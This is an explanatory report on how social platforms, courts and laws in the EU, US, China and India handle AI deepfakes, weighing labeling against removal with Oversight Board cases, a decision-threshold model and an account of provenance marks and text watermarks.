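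These conditions left a large gap. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a seven-second video based on real footage of President Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, where she had told him to put it. Someone had looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately, and the caption called him a "pedophile". In 2024, the Oversight Board agreed with Meta that the video could stay up. Meta's rule covered only AI-generated or AI-altered videos that showed people saying things they had not said, and this video was edited without AI and misrepresented Biden's actions. The loop was also too obvious to fool an average viewer.

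The Board nevertheless called the rule incoherent, because most phones can edit video and the result can mislead people as much as a deepfake can. It advised Meta to cover all manipulated media, however it was made, and to name the harms it wanted to prevent. The Board also said that if a manipulated video broke no other rule, Meta should label it instead of removing it, and should label every identical copy without waiting for a fact-checker.

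Meta adopted the central part of this advice. *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation* (Čejková) compares old versions of the company's rules and finds that in July 2024 Meta moved manipulated media from the list of misinformation it removes to the list it labels.

Meta's labels come in tiers. "AI Info" is an origin label, while "High Risk" and "High Risk AI" are for realistic media that Meta thinks could seriously deceive the public about something important. Neither "High Risk" label describes the content as false, but "High Risk AI" combines a statement of origin with a warning, as did the wording that lowered belief most in the survey experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues. Under Meta's *Misinformation* policy, the company "may" add a "High Risk" label but does not have to.

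Meta requires users to disclose realistic AI video and audio, but according to a company help page, it doesn't require a label for images. Whoever posted the fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon would not have had to label it on Facebook.

A case from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran shows how the tiers work in practice. A Facebook user posted a 23-second AI video of ruined buildings with the text "Live now - Haifa." Meta left it up because it judged the video unlikely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with politics (*AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict*, 2025). In March 2026, the Oversight Board decided that the video should have had a High Risk AI label. It also found that a video gets even the basic "AI Info" label only if the user discloses the AI or if someone escalates the post to Meta's policy staff, which rarely happens. Some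 members also wanted Meta to demote posts with High Risk AI labels (Oversight Board, 2026).

Meta responded in May. According to *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, by Board co-chair Mansour, Meta declined to write a separate standard for AI content and was still assessing whether it could use the High Risk labels more often and whether to publish its penalties for users who don't disclose AI. Mansour wanted Meta to go further but did not ask it to remove fakes in general. In his view, being AI-made or even misleading "is not in itself sufficient reason to restrict free expression".

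### YouTube, TikTok and X

YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI content that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never happened. Its *Disclosing use of GenAI content* gives a tornado moving towards a real city as an example that needs a label, and someone riding a unicorn as one that doesn't. Creators who repeatedly fail to disclose such content may have their videos removed or lose income.

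YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced more visible labels and automatic detection from May 2026. The label now appears below long videos and on top of short ones. If the detector flags a video by mistake, the creator can usually remove the label. A dishonest creator can also remove a correct label, unless the video carries C2PA metadata showing that AI made it, was made with YouTube's own AI tools, or was labeled by a human reviewer. The label alone doesn't affect recommendations or income.

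YouTube removes manipulated videos, including AI fakes, that mislead users and "may pose a serious risk of egregious harm". The March 2025 version of YouTube's *Misinformation policies* applies the same test to old footage presented as current.

TikTok's Community Guidelines require a label on realistic AI content and ban some of that content even with a label, according to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with the state's attorney general. The ban covers AI-made or heavily edited media that misleads people about a matter of public importance, such as an invented disaster, a fake news broadcast or a political endorsement that never happened. It also covers media that uses a private person's likeness without consent.

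Genuine footage with a false caption can get a milder penalty than AI-generated footage. TikTok gives the example of a video of a concert crowd falsely described as a political protest. TikTok keeps such a video out of its main feed, For You, but doesn't ban it. If someone had used AI to create the crowd and made the same claim, the rules would ban the video, although both versions could leave viewers with the same false belief.

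X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy prohibits deceptively sharing manipulated media, or genuine media out of context, if it may cause widespread confusion on public issues, endanger public safety or cause serious harm. X can limit a post's reach, require its deletion or suspend the account. Under the policy, X may also take no action if it can't reliably tell whether an item is misleading.

In January 2026 Elon Musk announced a "Manipulated media" label for X. According to PetaPixel's *Elon Musk Announces ‘Manipulated Media’ Label on X Images* (2026), the label would probably be hard to apply correctly, since Meta's early labels had flagged photographers who had only cropped a picture. In March X introduced penalties in response to a wave of fake videos of the war with Iran, one of which showed a rocket attack on an American jet and had tens of millions of views. According to The Source's *X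 Introduces Penalties for Creators Posting Misleading AI War ‘Content’* (2026), creators who post AI-made conflict footage without a label lose their share of advertising income for 90 days, and permanently after a second offense.

That penalty applies only to AI-generated content, so it misses older kinds of misleading media. 404 Media reports that for a decade, clips from the video game Arma 3 circulated as real footage at the start of every conflict. A creator who posts one of these clips breaks X's general rule on misleading media but not the rule that costs AI users their income.

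| Platform | Who must label realistic AI content | When it removes AI fakes | Genuine footage with a false caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Anyone who posts video or audio, but not images | When they break another rule, for example by risking imminent physical harm | The same harm rules apply |
| YouTube | Creators, for the realistic content described above | When they mislead and may pose a serious risk of egregious harm | The same harm test applies |
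| TikTok | Creators, for all realistic AI content | When they mislead about matters of public importance or harm individuals, even with a label | TikTok may only keep it out of the main feed |
| X | Creators who earn money from AI-made war footage | Sometimes, when they are deceptive and may cause confusion or harm; X may limit their reach instead | The same rule applies |

### Laws that require labels

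| Law | Start date | What needs a label | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | August 2, 2026 | Deepfakes and some AI text on public matters | People and organisations that use AI professionally |
| China's labeling measures | September 1, 2025 | AI-made text, images, audio and video | AI services, platforms and users |
| India's amended IT rules | February 20, 2026 | Realistic AI-made images, audio and video | AI services and large platforms |
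| California's AI Transparency Act | August 2, 2026 for AI companies and January 1, 2027 for large platforms, as amended in 2025 | AI-made images, audio and video | AI companies first, then platforms |

The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed several parts of the AI Act. The law firm Cobalt points out that it did not postpone the labeling duties, which began to apply on August 2.

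Article 50(4) requires labels on deepfakes and some AI-generated text, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered media that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Text needs a label only if someone publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest "without human review or editorial control", as the marketing news site PPC Land puts it. A publisher therefore doesn't have to label a false AI-written article if an editor has approved it and the publisher takes responsibility for it.

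The duty to label doesn't depend on whether the accompanying claim is true. A news site that illustrated the real Learjet crash with a realistic AI picture would have to label the picture, but one that published the old photograph of the Burj Khalifa with a false caption would not. Those are the two cases in which AI labels worsened people's judgments in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues.

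The Act also binds whoever uses the AI system, not the platform that hosts the result, and it exempts personal, non-professional use, so someone who makes a fake for fun and posts it under a private account doesn't have to label it. Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional need only a discreet notice that doesn't spoil them. According to the legal publisher Mondaq's article on the draft guidelines, doubtful cases don't qualify for this exception, and nobody has to label deepfakes that were already circulating before August 2.

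A voluntary code of practice sets out practical steps for complying with the Act. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it on June 10 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The Act separately requires AI companies to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output, a broader duty than visible labeling.

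China's measures go further by requiring platforms to check each upload for a hidden mark. If a platform finds one, it tells viewers that the content is AI-made. If there is no mark but the user declares the content to be AI-made, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI content. The measures also forbid people to delete or forge labels. These rules should increase the share of AI content that is labeled, but the "suspected" label resembles the one that Lin and Zhang tested, in which the words "detected as being generated by AI" made false science posts more credible.

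India's rules require large platforms to ask users whether a post is AI-made, check the answer by technical means and prominently label AI-made posts. The government dropped a draft requirement that the label fill a tenth of the image. Routine editing, such as color correction, needs no label.

California mainly regulates companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer a free tool for detecting it, and let users add a visible label. Large platforms will later have to show users the provenance information they find in files. Unlike the EU, California doesn't make the person posting a deepfake label it.

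### Laws that require removal or restrict the tool

The clearest removal duty in American federal law covers intimate images. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones that look authentic. Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a complaint process. They must now remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the platform requirements.

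A platform can't meet that duty to remove by adding a label, and the duty covers genuine intimate images as well as fabricated ones. The law also protects platforms that remove an image in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful. Platforms therefore have a reason to remove doubtful cases, since the legal risk lies in leaving an unlawful image up.

The EU has added two bans that cover an earlier stage, when people make the images. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) describes one on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, often called "nudification" apps, and one on systems for making child sexual abuse material. Both apply from December 2, 2026.

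The recitals of the law, in the text from the Council of the EU (2026), explain how far the ban reaches:

- A company whose AI system isn't meant for such images must still take "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent them. If people get around the safeguards, it must take corrective steps that are reasonable for the way it released the system.
- A user breaks the ban only by using AI for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Accidental results don't count.
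- The person must be identifiable and the depiction of them realistic, though the setting needn't be. Cartoonish and physically impossible bodies fall outside the ban.
- Changing the background of an existing intimate picture is not covered, but making the picture more revealing is.

According to the recitals, the ban is a justified limit on free expression because it is narrow. Targeting the tool also addresses a weakness of removal, since an abuser with a working app can replace a deleted picture in seconds. However, the ban can't delete existing pictures, and it will be hard to enforce against someone running an older open model on their own computer.

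### American courts and election deepfakes

American states have had less success regulating deepfakes of politicians. In 2024 the YouTuber Christopher Kohls published a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of her voice mocked her candidacy. He sued when California passed two laws on election deepfakes that September.

California's AB 2839 let people sue over materially deceptive media about candidates in the months around an election. The law exempted satire only if it carried a label in text at least as large as the largest other text in the video. The label would have filled the screen and obscured the joke in a parody video by Christopher Kohls, who challenged the law. In October 2024, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of it.

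Mendez treated the label as compelled speech. The First Amendment protects people from being forced to express a message, but courts are lenient when the state requires plain factual notices in advertising. California argued that its label was similar. Mendez held that the lenient test didn't apply to political parody, so the state had to show that it had chosen the least restrictive way to protect elections. But he thought people could answer deceptive videos with speech of their own. He did leave in place a requirement for spoken notices in audio-only content.

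In August 2025 Mendez ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. He also struck down AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. He based the second ruling on Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so it did not settle whether requiring platforms to remove or label such content would violate the First Amendment.

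Courts have also found a different kind of disclosure requirement unconstitutional, in a case brought by X. California's AB 587 had required social media companies to report how they handle contested categories of content. TikTok left that information out of its 2026 filing because of the ruling.

A labeling law is therefore more likely to survive in an American court if the label it requires is small, factual and unlikely to interrupt the message. But people may overlook a small label, as some participants in Wittenberg's experiments did with a small banner. California's AI Transparency Act avoids part of the problem by letting users choose whether to add a visible label, though this also lets people who want to deceive leave it off.

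### When a false claim is enough

Meta says it has no general ban on falsehoods because users would not know what such a rule prohibited. Facts change and people know different things, so Meta can't list in advance everything that is false. It instead removes false claims on subjects where it expects harm, including wrong voting dates and claims that vaccines cause autism or that bleach cures disease.

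Removal under these lists comes close to removal for falsity alone. A moderator removing a post that claims vaccines cause autism doesn't have to show that the post will stop a parent from vaccinating a child, because health authorities and Meta have judged the harm for the whole category. Even so, the lists are based more on expected harm than on falsity. Users may post that flu vaccines don't prevent infection, but Meta removes the same claim about the polio vaccine.

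TikTok's ban on denying climate change is a better counterexample because it covers false statements about the existence, causes and effects of climate change without requiring any link to imminent harm. TikTok's broad rule against misleading AI media is another, since "a matter of public importance" is a much looser condition than physical danger.

Some governments also act directly against deceptive content. India's rules require AI services to use technical measures against unlawful output, including deceptive depictions of real people and events. Platforms there must remove unlawful content within three hours of an order from a court or the government. In China, authorities detained the publisher of the invented bridge collapse in Chongqing. Both countries give the authorities more power to decide which falsehoods are unlawful than American courts would allow.

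Platforms can also remove claims that nobody has shown to be false. Meta removes "unverifiable rumours" when its expert partners think they could lead directly to violence. During an outbreak of ethnic violence, for example, people may act on a rumour about an attack on a village before anyone can disprove it. Moderators can remove the rumour once they have evidence of danger, which local organisations may have within hours, without waiting for evidence about the event, which may take days.

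## The arguments for labeling and for removal

In September 2026 the Oversight Board decided what Meta should do about a deepfake of a Scottish local politician, and its members split over both labeling and removal. According to the Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), a Facebook user posted the video the previous November. It shows a Labour councillor apparently welcoming refugees "even if they rape our women", which she never said. The user put it in an album with a real photograph of her and several other named women at a protest against the far right, and the album had more than 5,000 views.

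The councillor and another person reported the video and then appealed, but Meta's systems never sent it to a human reviewer. When the Board took up the case, Meta decided that the video needed neither removal nor a label. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) argues that the councillor was a public figure, that the claim about rape concerned only some refugees, and that the video seemed meant as comedy, so it was unlikely to deceive the public about something important.

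The Board overruled Meta on September 17, but its members disagreed on two questions.

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Is the video hate speech? | Yes. It accuses refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes, so Meta must remove it. | No. Its target is the councillor's supposed views, and political speech should be harder to remove. |
| If it weren't hate speech, what should Meta do about the deception? | Add a "High Risk AI" label. | Some members wanted only the milder "AI Info" label. Others wanted removal, because the harm was grave and Meta rarely applies AI labels. |

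The Board ordered removal because of what the video alleged about refugees. The same reasoning would apply if a human actor had played the councillor. Most members preferred a label as the response to the deception alone.

A companion case decided the same day concerned a young Muslim woman in Europe who campaigns on women's health. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes a news interview altered so that she seemed to announce her appointment to an official health role, then exercise and give dietary advice while eating junk food. *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* (Kitson, 2026) reports that videos and pictures mocking her had tens of millions of views. Meta had left the video up because its rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery" didn't cover invented conduct. The Board ordered Meta to remove it under the rules on bullying and harassment.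 It had refused to apply those rules to the councillor's video because elected officials get less protection than private individuals.

The Board also made recommendations. Kitson counts twelve, while Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, counts nine. The Board asked Meta to use "High Risk" labels more widely, show the labeled posts lower in the feed, put a warning screen in front of some AI content and punish accounts that repeatedly share deceptive fakes. Only one of the main proposals would widen removal, by letting private individuals get fakes removed that show them saying or doing things they did not. Meta must carry out the two removals but may reject the recommendations, which it had 60 days to answer.

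### The case for labeling

Supporters of labeling believe that adults are entitled to judge for themselves. A company that deletes whatever it considers false makes that judgment for them, and it may have its own interests in politics. When the Oversight Board advised Meta to label manipulated media in 2024, its co-chair Michael McConnell said in the announcement that political speech needs firm protection, which sometimes covers false claims that are not demonstrably harmful.

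Critics reply that a fake recording interferes with the judgment this argument protects, because viewers who think the councillor's video is real are weighing opinions she doesn't hold. Supporters of labeling can accept this, since a label tells viewers that the video is fake. However, a label helps only viewers who notice and believe it. This answer also leaves out the interests of refugees and the councillor, who bear much of the risk from the video and have no say in how carefully strangers judge it.

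Another premise of labeling is that corrections inform people. If Meta deletes a fake, people who have already seen it learn nothing from the deletion, and neither do people who meet the claim elsewhere. A label reaches later viewers. The objection is that labels have a small effect, typically lowering belief by 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations in survey experiments, and often arrive too late. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* says Meta argued that by the time its staff looked at a post with a fake video of ruined buildings in Haifa, too much time had passed for a label to be relevant.

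The premise also gives less support to leaving the fake up than it seems to, because a platform can delete a video and still inform people by posting a correction in its place. The correction would probably reach fewer people than the video, and they couldn't compare it with the original.

Supporters of labeling add that a platform can undo a wrong label more easily than a wrong removal. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Users choose which decisions to dispute, so this isn't the error rate for all removals, but it shows that platforms often misjudge the contested ones.

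But Appeals Centre Europe also overturned 63% of the decisions it reviewed in which a platform had left up potentially harmful content. Those mistakes are hard to undo as well. The councillor's video stayed on Facebook for ten months, and deleting it in September could not change what people had thought of her since November. Labeling does less damage than removal if the platform is wrong to act, but it also prevents less harm if the platform is right, so whether labeling is the better choice depends on how sure the platform is.

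Supporters also value the record that labeling preserves. Journalists can examine a post that stays up, and voters can see who published it. An archive open to approved researchers would serve some of these purposes better, because a labeled post may still disappear. The Haifa video disappeared, along with the page that posted it, when Meta disabled the accounts of the people running the page. Meta did this because it found, after the Board asked about the page, that they had broken rules on fake engagement and identity, not because the video was fake.

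### The case for removal

Defenders of free speech often argue that even false opinions are useful, because answering them tests and strengthens true ones. Supporters of removal reply that a fabricated recording adds nothing to that process, because it supplies invented evidence instead of an opinion. People who oppose housing refugees in Scotland, for example, can argue their case without faking a recording of a councillor.

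This is a good reason to think the public loses little when a platform removes a deceptive fake. But it doesn't show that the fake does enough harm to justify removal, and it applies equally to an invented quotation in plain text. A fake can also express something true or sincere, as an AI image of a blood-spattered schoolbag did after a real attack on a school. And a fake is evidence about whoever published it, which matters if the publisher is running for office.

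A stronger argument for removal is that a fake can wrong the person it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake. Sexual images are the clearest example. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* on explicit fakes of public figures supported removal and suggested that "non-consensual" would be a clearer term than Meta's "derogatory sexualized photoshop". Viewers can learn from a label that the woman didn't pose for the picture, but she still hasn't consented to it. In a later case about a sexualised AI impersonation, experts told the Board that victims benefit most from rapid removal and from ways to flag content that don't depend on the victim reporting it. The campaigner's case is similar, since people can laugh at an absurd exercise video without believing she made it.

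Consent can't be the test for every depiction, though, or cartoonists would need permission from the politicians they draw. The Board therefore gives public figures less protection. In a comment on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), Pavlo Burdiak of the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, a Ukrainian organisation, objected that Meta gives a local councillor no more protection than a cabinet minister, although she may have no press office or legal team. He proposed separate levels of protection for senior and local officials. The councillor in the case told the Board that the invented words "run contrary to everything" she stands for, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026).

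A broader right to removal would increase the liar's dividend, because people could get genuine recordings taken down by falsely claiming they are fake. Such a right therefore needs proof of fabrication from someone other than the person depicted, and a local councillor may not have time to wait for it.

Supporters of removal also cite Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, in which fakes still influenced people who had been warned. But removal does nothing for people who have already seen a fake.

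The Board members who wanted removal for deception alone also argued that a platform should not rely on a label it seldom applies. That seems right as a criticism of Meta, but it doesn't obviously favor removal. Nobody at Meta reviewed the councillor's video despite two reports and two appeals, so a rule requiring its removal would have made no difference. A platform has to find and examine fakes before it can label or remove them.

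Neither argument addresses why people make fakes. In another comment to the Board, Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism described creators abroad who earn money from racist AI content about British politics. One in Pakistan told the Bureau that a single page, Britain Today, brought in $1,500 a month, a figure the Bureau could not verify. A deepfake of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, praising "rape gangs" had 400,000 views before McIntyre reported it. McIntyre thinks new pages will replace deleted ones as long as the income continues, and wants Meta to check more carefully who may earn money on its platforms. The page behind the Haifa video had also been eligible to earn money.

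### A rule for choosing

Most of these premises are matters of degree, so a calculation can help combine them. Let p be the platform's confidence that an item is a harmful fake, and h the harm it would do if the platform did nothing. Removal prevents a share r of that harm, and a label prevents a smaller share e. If the item is genuine or harmless, removing it does harm W and labeling it does harm w.

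Compared with a label, removal prevents additional harm of h × (r − e) if the item is a harmful fake, and costs an additional W − w if it isn't. The platform should therefore remove the item rather than label it when

p × h × (r − e) > (1 − p) × (W − w).

Solving for p gives the confidence that the platform needs:

threshold = (W − w) ÷ (W − w + h × (r − e)).

Suppose, using invented numbers and units, that removal prevents 90% of a fake's harm and a label prevents 30%, while a wrong removal does 80 units of harm and a wrong label does 10. Removal is then better than labeling if the probability that the content is fake exceeds a threshold. For a very harmful fake that would do 100 units of harm, the threshold is 70 ÷ (70 + 60), or 54%. For a trivial one that would do 5 units, it is 70 ÷ (70 + 3), or 96%.

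By the same reasoning, a label is better than doing nothing when p × h × e > (1 − p) × w.

| Confidence that the item is a harmful fake | Very harmful fake (h = 100) | Trivial fake (h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | below 25% | below 87% |
| Label | 25% to 54% | 87% to 96% |
| Remove | above 54% | above 96% |

A platform shouldn't treat a detector's output as the probability that an image is harmful. Where AI-made images are rare, most of the images a detector flags can be genuine, and only some of the rest are harmful. In that case, a flag alone would rarely justify even a label.

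Delay changes the thresholds. If, as in the earlier example, the platform can label a very harmful fake with 80% of its views still to come but remove it only with 40% to come, removal would prevent 36% of the total harm and the label 24%. The threshold for removal would then rise from 54% to 85%. But the platform could also do both, and many disputes about labeling and removal are about which it should do first. Labeling at the first point and removing at the second would prevent 48% of the harm, because the label would reduce the harm from views that occur before removal.

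The rule leaves out downranking and the way labels on some items make unlabeled ones seem more credible. It assumes the platform can estimate its own confidence honestly, although Meta has a financial interest in keeping popular posts up and a political interest in not offending governments. It also adds everyone's gains and losses together. People who think the campaigner has a right not to appear in such a video, or that political speech is a right, will not accept that large enough losses to others could outweigh that right.

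### Four hard cases

A platform may be certain that a satirical video is AI-made and still doubt that it is harmful, so p can be low. If the platform thinks there is a 40% chance that a realistic clip will seriously deceive people, a label is the better choice under the invented numbers for a very harmful fake. Meta classed the councillor's video as satire, but the majority on the Board didn't accept that this excused it from a label. Burdiak suggests asking whether a reasonable viewer could believe that the person really made the statement, and dropping the exemption for satire if nothing in the post indicates that it was made up.

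The main objection to labels is that they can spoil a joke, as California's compulsory text would have done by filling the screen of Kohls's parody. A small "AI-generated" notice does much less damage. According to Bot Mutiny, some members of the Board regarded the councillor's video as a familiar kind of political satire that Meta should label but not demote.

A suspected fake flood warning is a hard case because leaving up a fake or removing a genuine warning could lead to deaths. Wrongly labeling a genuine warning might do nearly as much damage as removing it, since people may ignore an evacuation order marked as AI-made.

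Suppose that a fake warning does 1,000 units of harm, removing a real one does 800 and labeling a real one does 400, while r and e stay the same. Removal then beats doing nothing once p exceeds 47%, and a label is never the best choice. It would leave too much of the panic in place if the warning is fake and create too much doubt if it is real. Different numbers could make a label worthwhile again, but it isn't always a safe compromise. The better course is to ask the flood agency, which can usually settle the matter quickly, and then, if the warning is fake, to replace it with the agency's statement.

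Meta's rules allow it to remove a false claim that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm. But Meta has relied on outside partners to identify these claims. After the Haifa case, the Oversight Board asked Meta not to make swift review depend solely on those partners.

When a politician posts a fake about a rival, removing it protects the rival and, just before a vote, may be the only measure fast enough to help. But removal also hides from voters the fact that a candidate spread a forgery, which they may want to consider. A company that deletes a candidate's posts during a campaign is also intervening in the election, and it can't repair a mistake after polling day. These considerations favor labeling the post prominently as false and keeping it out of recommendations and advertising, unless the fake gives wrong information about how to vote or contains something that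 warrants removal whoever posted it.

Such a label is useful only if the platform applies it in time. Before Hungary's election of April 2026, a user posted an AI-made video of the politician Péter Magyar. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election*, Meta said the video would not have needed a label, partly because it was posted "well in advance" of the vote and seemed intended as comedy. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, responded that platforms should apply an informative label whenever content has a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. That seems the better test, since voters form opinions of candidates long before an election.

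The rule gives a strange result for a fake that has already been widely debunked. The fake does little harm if few people still believe it, but the platform is almost certain that it is fake. If the platform is 99% sure that it is also harmful, even slightly, the rule recommends removal because 99% is above the 96% threshold.

The rule gives a strange answer because it includes the harm of removing something by mistake but not the loss of the record when a platform correctly removes a fake. For a trivial fake with h = 5, removal prevents only three more units of harm than a label. If losing the record does more than three units of harm, removal is never worthwhile, however sure the platform is.

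The Oversight Board's *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label* concerned a video posted during a political crisis in the Philippines, after former president Rodrigo Duterte's extradition to the International Criminal Court. The video was nearly identical to content fact-checkers had already examined. The Board agreed with Meta that the video could stay up, but thought it should have carried a "High-Risk" label. A sexual fake is different, because debunking it does little to reduce the harm to the person depicted.

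### What the public prefers

Surveys suggest that most people want platforms to act on misleading content, but that support falls as the measures get stricter. *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (2023) asked people what search engines should do about two kinds of results.

| Measure | Misleading results: support | Misleading results: oppose | Offensive results: support | Offensive results: oppose |
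|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform users | 84% | 10% | 85% | 8% |
| Reduce reach | 64% | 22% | 54% | 32% |
| Remove | 58% | 30% | 43% | 41% |

Respondents could support more than one measure, and many of those who wanted information must also have wanted removal. They were more willing to remove misleading search results than offensive ones. The Oversight Board took nearly the opposite position on the councillor's video. Most members would have removed it as hate speech but only labeled it as a deception. The comparison is loose, because "offensive" covers much milder content than accusing all refugees of sexual crimes. Removing a search result is also a milder step than removing a post, since the web page stays online.

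Americans' views depend partly on their politics. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (2022) describes a poll in which the vast majority of respondents thought platforms should try to reduce the spread of misinformation, including 67.2% of strong Republicans. In another study it describes, researchers asked people whether platforms should remove specific posts, including ones that denied the Holocaust or opposed vaccination. Large majorities favored action, but more Democrats than Republicans did.

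These surveys covered misleading content in general, predate the spread of realistic AI video, and gave respondents no information about how well each measure works. Popularity doesn't show that a measure works, since most participants in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues wanted labels that had not improved their judgment. Majority support may help a platform keep its users' trust, but it is a weak answer to the free-speech objection, because protections for political speech exist partly to shield unpopular speakers from majorities.

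## How AI developers mark their outputs

Before a platform can put an origin label on a post, it has to find out that AI made the content. The easiest way is for the company that runs the AI system to mark the output when the system generates it. The company can put a visible mark on a picture, attach a signed record to the file, or hide a watermark in the content itself. The mark's effect depends on whether it survives until somebody posts the file and whether the platform shows it to users.

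### Visible marks

A visible mark is a logo or a few words on the picture or video. In late 2025, OpenAI's video app Sora and Google's video tool Veo both put visible marks on their videos, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). Sora's mark was the word "Sora". Viewers can see a visible mark without software, and it stays on the video even on platforms that don't label AI content.

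The visible Sora mark on OpenAI's videos is easy to remove, since anyone can see where it is. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that services for stripping the mark soon appeared online. OpenAI also left it off some videos, including those that software developers made through its programming interface. Even when the mark is present, it only informs people who know what Sora is. Other viewers might take the word for the name of a TV channel.

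According to OpenAI's help page, OpenAI adds a visible mark to still images only if the user asks for one in the prompt. Images made to deceive people are therefore unlikely to have one.

### Signed records

Most large AI companies attach records, known publicly as Content Credentials, to their outputs. These records follow the C2PA standard, named after the industry group that maintains it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity.

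1. **Record.** The software that makes the file writes a set of statements about it, for example that a certain AI model generated the picture on a certain date.
2. **Fingerprint.** The software calculates a cryptographic hash of the picture, like the ones that platforms use to find exact copies, and adds it to the statements.
3. **Signature.** The software bundles the statements and signs the bundle with a secret key that only the company holds. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls the signed bundle a manifest.
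4. **Check.** Anyone's software can recalculate the fingerprint, use the company's public key to test the signature, and look up whether the signer is one it trusts.

If someone edits the flames out of a signed AI picture of a fire, the fingerprint in its record no longer matches the picture. If someone rewrites the record to name a camera instead of an AI model, the signature is no longer valid. "Tamper-evident" is therefore a more accurate description of these records than "tamperproof", the word news reports often use. The records are hard to forge but easily lost, and a file that has lost its record looks the same as one that never had one.

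Checking the signature on a provenance record shows who signed its statements but can't show that they are true, so the check's value depends on the signer's honesty. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the company's checking service credits a picture to OpenAI only if the record passes validation, names OpenAI as the issuer and states that AI generated the content. If the record fails validation, users shouldn't rely on anything in it.

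An exact fingerprint also stops matching when a platform compresses a picture to save space. The C2PA standard therefore allows a second, looser link between a picture and its record. imgkey's *Hard bindings vs soft bindings* describes this link as a perceptual fingerprint or a watermark identifier that survives moderate changes. A platform that receives a picture without its record could use the link to find the record in a database, provided that somebody runs the database and the platform searches it.

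### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is part of the content, so it remains when the file's metadata is removed. Google DeepMind's SynthID, for example, changes an image by amounts too small to see, in a pattern a detector recognises. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026, in addition to C2PA records. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that a record can contain details such as the model and the date but often gets lost, while a watermark survives more changes but contains little information beyond the fact that it is there. Heavy editing can destroy either the record or the watermark.

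Text has no pixels to adjust, so a text watermark has to be in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and usually several tokens would do. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) sets out the best-known method, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023). At each step, a secret rule uses the preceding text to pick out part of the vocabulary as favored, and the system makes the favored tokens a little more likely. Readers notice nothing. A detector that knows the rule counts the favored tokens and calculates

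z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens, g is the number of favored ones, and γ is the share that would be favored by chance. The top line is the surplus of favored tokens over the number expected, and the bottom line is the typical size of a chance surplus.

Suppose half of the vocabulary is favored at each step, and 130 of a passage's 200 tokens are favored. Chance alone would give about 100, with a typical variation of about 7, so z = 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. Under the bell curve, the chance of a z that high in unmarked text is about 1 in 90,000. The exact coin-flip probability is about 1 in 75,000. A platform that checked ten million human-written passages of this length and flagged every one with 130 or more favored tokens would wrongly flag about 130 of them.

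The rule depends on the preceding words, so a repeated phrase gets the same result each time, unlike repeated coin flips. A human-written song with a long chorus could score high by accident. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026), a study of the reliability of seven text watermarks and three image watermarks, therefore counts each combination of word and context once and uses exact probabilities for this method instead of the z formula. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also notes that the z formula gives more false alarms than it should.

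The score depends heavily on length. If 65% of tokens are favored, as in the example, z is 0.3 × √T. For 400 tokens, z is 6, which about one passage in a billion would reach by chance. For 50 tokens, z is about 2.1, which about one in 60 would reach. The caption of the fake Pentagon picture has about 16 tokens, giving a z of 1.2, which roughly one human caption in nine would reach. A text watermark is therefore close to useless for captions, which are often the false part of a post. It could work on long articles and on multi-paragraph posts that spread health rumors.

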